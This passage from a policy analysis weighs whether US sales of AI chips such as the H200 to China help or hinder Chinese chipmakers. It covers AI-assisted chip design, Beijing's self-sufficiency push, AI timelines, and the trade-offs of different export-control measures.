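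Under the generous assumptions of the earlier estimate, AI could add the equivalent of about 370,000 H100s a year to Huawei's output. China could achieve much of that gain with the chips it already has. The chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 would have provided at least as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Their direct use in training and running AI models therefore matters far more than any help they would give Chinese chipmakers.

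Sales could also help without any use of AI, by giving Chinese companies chips to study. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), by the Washington think tank FDD, warns that without controls these companies would stockpile US parts, measure their own against them, and reverse-engineer them where possible. However, an engineer needs only a few chips to test or reverse-engineer them, and China already has many thousands. FDD also writes that China cannot reverse-engineer leading-edge American chips without EUV lithography.

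### How sales could hold back Chinese chipmakers

Besides bringing in money, customers help a chipmaker improve its products. Large orders give its fab practice, which raises yields. Customers' engineers also find bugs and adapt their programs to the chip, which matters a lot for Huawei because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei's engineers could see what went wrong. If DeepSeek could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted, it would have had less reason to try Ascends.

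Huang argued to Patel that by leaving China, US companies let Chinese chipmakers grow large and build their own ecosystem of software and developers. He said that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that Chinese open models might come to run best on Chinese chips. Companies in other countries would then have a reason to buy Chinese chips as these models spread.

Huang had already said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero (Fortune, 2025). He must have meant new sales at that point, because Chinese companies had only 41% of their home market in 2025, according to Chan's figures.

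*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that US companies need foreign revenue to pay for their next products, and that bans give Chinese companies a stronger incentive and a larger market. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion from the restrictions on the H20 chip alone.

The point about research money has become much weaker since then. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up about 2% of it. Nvidia can afford to develop its next chip without those sales.

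There is better evidence that bans help Chinese suppliers. CSIS reports that the Chinese government had pressed companies for decades to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were generally better. After the US controls, companies also had to worry about losing their foreign supply. Chinese equipment makers had 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls and 35% in 2025. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese companies to hold half of the country's AI chip market in 2026.

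The equipment figures are the most striking, but they show the effect of controls on equipment more than of controls on AI chips. The figures for AI chips are hard to interpret because Beijing was also pushing companies toward local technology. Cambricon's revenue rose about 44-fold to $402.7 million in the first half of 2025. Fortune (2025) links the company's record profit to Beijing's push, for which officials cited security concerns and uncertainty about US controls. These figures don't show how much Cambricon would have sold if only one of the two governments had acted.

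### Would Beijing protect its chipmakers anyway?

FDD, Smith and Burack, and Asia Society all reply that China's push for self-sufficiency began in 2014, well before the US controls on AI chips. Smith and Burack, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, say China has spent more than $150 billion on the effort since then. They add that Xi Jinping told government and industry in 2020 to replace imports, and they expect Chinese companies to drop Nvidia as soon as Huawei catches up.

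Export controls may have made China's policy of chip self-sufficiency more effective, though Washington did not create that policy. China aimed to supply 70% of its own chips by 2025 and reached only about 30%, according to CSIS. Subsidies had paid for factories but had not persuaded many customers to accept worse chips. Fear of losing foreign supply gave those customers a reason to switch.

Beijing's current policies provide a stronger counterargument. Bresnick reports that after discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, Beijing told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. It also plans to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with at least 80% of core technology coming from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026).

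Beijing has treated the H200 similarly. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that buyers had to keep most of the H200s the US had licensed for them outside mainland China. Chinese chipmakers therefore keep a large protected market even when the US allows sales. Bresnick concludes that stricter US controls would do little to strengthen China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing already expects that Washington could cut off supply at any time.

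Imports would also take few sales from Huawei now, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Suppose Chinese customers want three million AI chips, Chinese companies can make two million, and US companies sell 900,000. The Chinese companies would still sell all two million. They might have to accept lower prices, but their fabs would gain just as much production experience. They would lose orders only if total supply exceeded demand, which could happen in a few years if SMIC and China's memory makers expand as planned.

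Anthropic also mentions an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the concern that US chips would slow self-sufficiency and called the impact of supplying them "huge, really huge". Cloud companies want to buy the best chips, so they have a good reason to tell Beijing that imports do no harm. The remark is better evidence of how much Chinese companies want US chips than of how the chips would affect Huawei.

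Sales probably would not keep China dependent on Nvidia either. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China, and Chinese companies still built strong competitors. Huang answered that people can easily switch to another brand of car, while moving software to another type of chip takes a lot of time and work. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a company with good engineers can switch, but smaller companies may find it too expensive.

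### Comparing the two effects

Chip sales speed up China's hardware if they help its chip developers more than they hurt its chipmakers. To compare the two effects, we have to measure them in the same unit, such as money for research. The following example uses invented but plausible numbers:

- Chinese companies import 800,000 H200s at $25,000 each, or $20 billion in total.
- They use 1% of these, or 8,000 chips, for chip work. At $3 an hour, renting that many would cost about $210 million a year, or $1.05 billion over five years.
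- Some of the imports replace purchases of Chinese chips, dollar for dollar. Chinese chipmakers spend 20% of their revenue on research, so each lost dollar of sales costs them 20 cents of research money.

| Share of imports that replace Chinese chips | Research money lost | Computing power gained for chip work | Net effect on Chinese chip research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1.05 billion | +$1.05 billion |
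| 10% | $0.4 billion | $1.05 billion | +$0.65 billion |
| 26% | About $1.05 billion | $1.05 billion | About zero |
| 50% | $2 billion | $1.05 billion | −$0.95 billion |

In this example, sales help Chinese chip research if less than about a quarter of the imports replace Chinese chips, and hurt it if more do. The share is probably low now, because Huawei can sell everything it makes. But the benefit may also be small, since chip designers who need the computing power of 8,000 H200s could get it from chips already in China.

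The example leaves out several things that could change the result. The Chinese government could replace the lost research money, since it has spent roughly $14 billion a year on the industry since 2014, and even a loss of $2 billion would be manageable. The table also leaves out the production experience and customer feedback that Chinese companies would lose, and any better AI models that Chinese companies would train on the other 99% of the chips.

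A comparison would need data on how long Chinese chip projects take, and how good the chips are, with different amounts of computing power. It would also need data on how orders for Chinese chips change when imports become available. Companies keep most of this secret. Changes in US policy could in principle serve as experiments, but Beijing often changed its own policy at about the same time, as it did with the H20.

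### Why the answer depends on timing

The case for controls also depends on how soon much more powerful AI arrives. ICLE, a US research centre on law and economics, asks whether transformative AI is two to three years away or a decade or more. If it takes a decade or more, China may become self-sufficient first, and the controls will have sped up that process while costing US companies sales. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that powerful AI might arrive by 2027, and concluded that controls would have the most effect if the US applied them immediately.

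Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues for looser controls. It accepts that a blockade might make sense if the US were only a few years away from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. But it says that AI progress has plateaued and that controls therefore mainly shut US suppliers out of a huge market and let Chinese chips take their place. It adds that controls have a limited effect anyway, since Zhipu built its GLM-5 model entirely with Chinese chips.

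AI progress since the essay came out in February 2026 has made its claim of a plateau out of date. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to a model called Mythos Preview, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By November, OpenAI's models were improving circuits that AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised. By the essay's own reasoning, faster progress strengthens the case for controls. The essay also cites Tal Feldman and former National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, who want the US to tighten controls throughout the chip supply chain if superintelligence is achievable.

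China's chip output changes slowly because a leading-edge chip usually takes 18 to 36 months to develop and a new fab takes years to build. If transformative AI arrives within two years, neither AI-assisted design nor lost customers will have changed that output much, and the number of chips China already has will matter far more. Over ten years, both effects could build up through several generations of chips.

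The claim that chip sales speed up China's hardware matters least on short timelines, where the general case for export controls is strongest. On long timelines the claim matters more, but so does the risk that a ban strengthens Huawei.

The one important exception is if AI soon becomes able to do most chip research by itself, because a country with more computing power could then run more AI researchers. An H200 that a Chinese company buys today might still be working by then. Fabs and experiments would still limit how fast the feedback loop could run, but computing power would be worth much more to chip developers than it is now.

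### What different policies would do

The US could try to slow AI-assisted chip work in China in several ways. The table compares how directly each would slow that work, what its drawbacks would be and how companies could get around it.

| Policy | Effect on AI-assisted chip work | Main cost | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the number of AI chips | Small, because agents need few chips | Lost sales and possible Chinese retaliation | Smuggling, or using more of the weaker chips |
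| Limit rented computing power | Small for design agents, larger for training models | Lost sales to data centres in Asia | Renting from several separate data centres |
| Restrict EDA software | Potentially large for design | Lost software sales, and a stronger push for Chinese tools | Existing copies, or purchases through other companies |
| Restrict chipmaking equipment | Large for manufacturing, with or without AI | Lost equipment sales, and disputes with allies | Stockpiles, or fabs that claim to make only older chips |
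| Restrict access to AI models | Moderate, mostly for difficult design tasks | Extra checks on legitimate users | False accounts, or open-weight models |
| Enforce end-use conditions | Direct if inspectors can see the work | Inspectors, records and slower licences | False declarations, or moving the work to other chips |

The current rule lets companies ship China up to half as many H200s as US customers have received. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that this could allow up to two million sales. They would prefer to limit exports so that the US keeps about eight or nine times China's computing power. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1. If the US had 100 units of computing power and China had 10, a minimum ratio of 8 to 1 would let China's total rise to 12.5.

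To apply such a ratio, officials have to know how much computing power China has. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and estimates of smuggling are similarly uncertain. Either ratio would also leave Chinese companies with far more chips than their design agents need.

Smuggling makes any limit less effective. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Asia Society says the method was as simple as relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse. Limits on each chip's performance have had other weaknesses. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, regulators writing the early rules underestimated how well companies could use large numbers of weaker chips, and manufacturers could understate how fast their chips exchanged data.

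China can also retaliate. SemiAnalysis reports that China cut off supplies of rare earth minerals and magnets to the US, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume Nvidia's sales to China to get them back. Losing these materials hurts the US more than Nvidia's lost revenue does, because many American manufacturers need them.

**Rented computing power.** The investment bank Jefferies expects the November 2026 rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That would be about 10 to 14% of Nvidia's current annual rate. Interim chief executive Colette Kress does not expect the rule to reduce total revenue, because other customers are waiting for Nvidia's newer chips.

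A company could run hundreds of design agents without reaching the rule's threshold, and could run more by renting from separate data centres that do not work as a unit. The rule should have more effect on Chinese companies that train large models abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia.

A broad ban on EDA software would affect chip design directly, whether people or agents do it. Chinese companies could keep using the copies they have, but without updates these would become less useful for new manufacturing processes. The 2025 restrictions lasted only five weeks, too short to show how well Chinese companies would cope. A longer ban would also give Chinese EDA developers the customers they need, much as a chip ban does for Huawei.

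Restrictions on chipmaking machines target the main bottleneck and limit what AI can achieve in Chinese fabs. ITIF opposes broad chip bans but supports these restrictions because "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that controls on AI chips can succeed only if Huawei and SMIC cannot offer a good alternative. Equipment controls help keep them from offering one.

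The controls have large gaps, however. SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2023, although the US controls were meant to stop it at 16 or 14 nm. Gradient Flow's *Why AI Efficiency Outruns Hardware Shortages* reports that China imported $30.9 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in 2024, and describes this as deliberate stockpiling. Japan and the Netherlands supplied two thirds of it, so the US needs their help. US equipment makers told CSIS that Chinese fabs were replacing American machines, and that their sales in China were growing much more slowly than they otherwise would have as a result.

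American companies could refuse to let Chinese chip designers use their frontier models. Losing access would matter most for diagnosing difficult problems and planning whole designs, because open-weight models can already do much of the routine work. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect US models' answers and train their own models on them. Chip designers could also use false accounts to get around such a restriction.

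Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining limits on computing power with checks on who uses frontier models and what they ask. Evading all of these would be harder than evading one. But companies would have to monitor many legitimate customers to find a few chip designers, and a request to write Verilog is normal for an engineer in any country.

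**End-use conditions.** BIS could forbid buyers to use H200s for chip design and inspect their records. This is in theory the most precise policy, because it would leave other sales alone. But Asia Society writes that the present system relies on paper declarations and the good faith of intermediaries. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, which would have left them less time to examine each buyer's plans. Even with a well-staffed agency, Alibaba could obey the condition and still use AI to design chips, because it could run its design agents on its own chips and use its H200s for other work.
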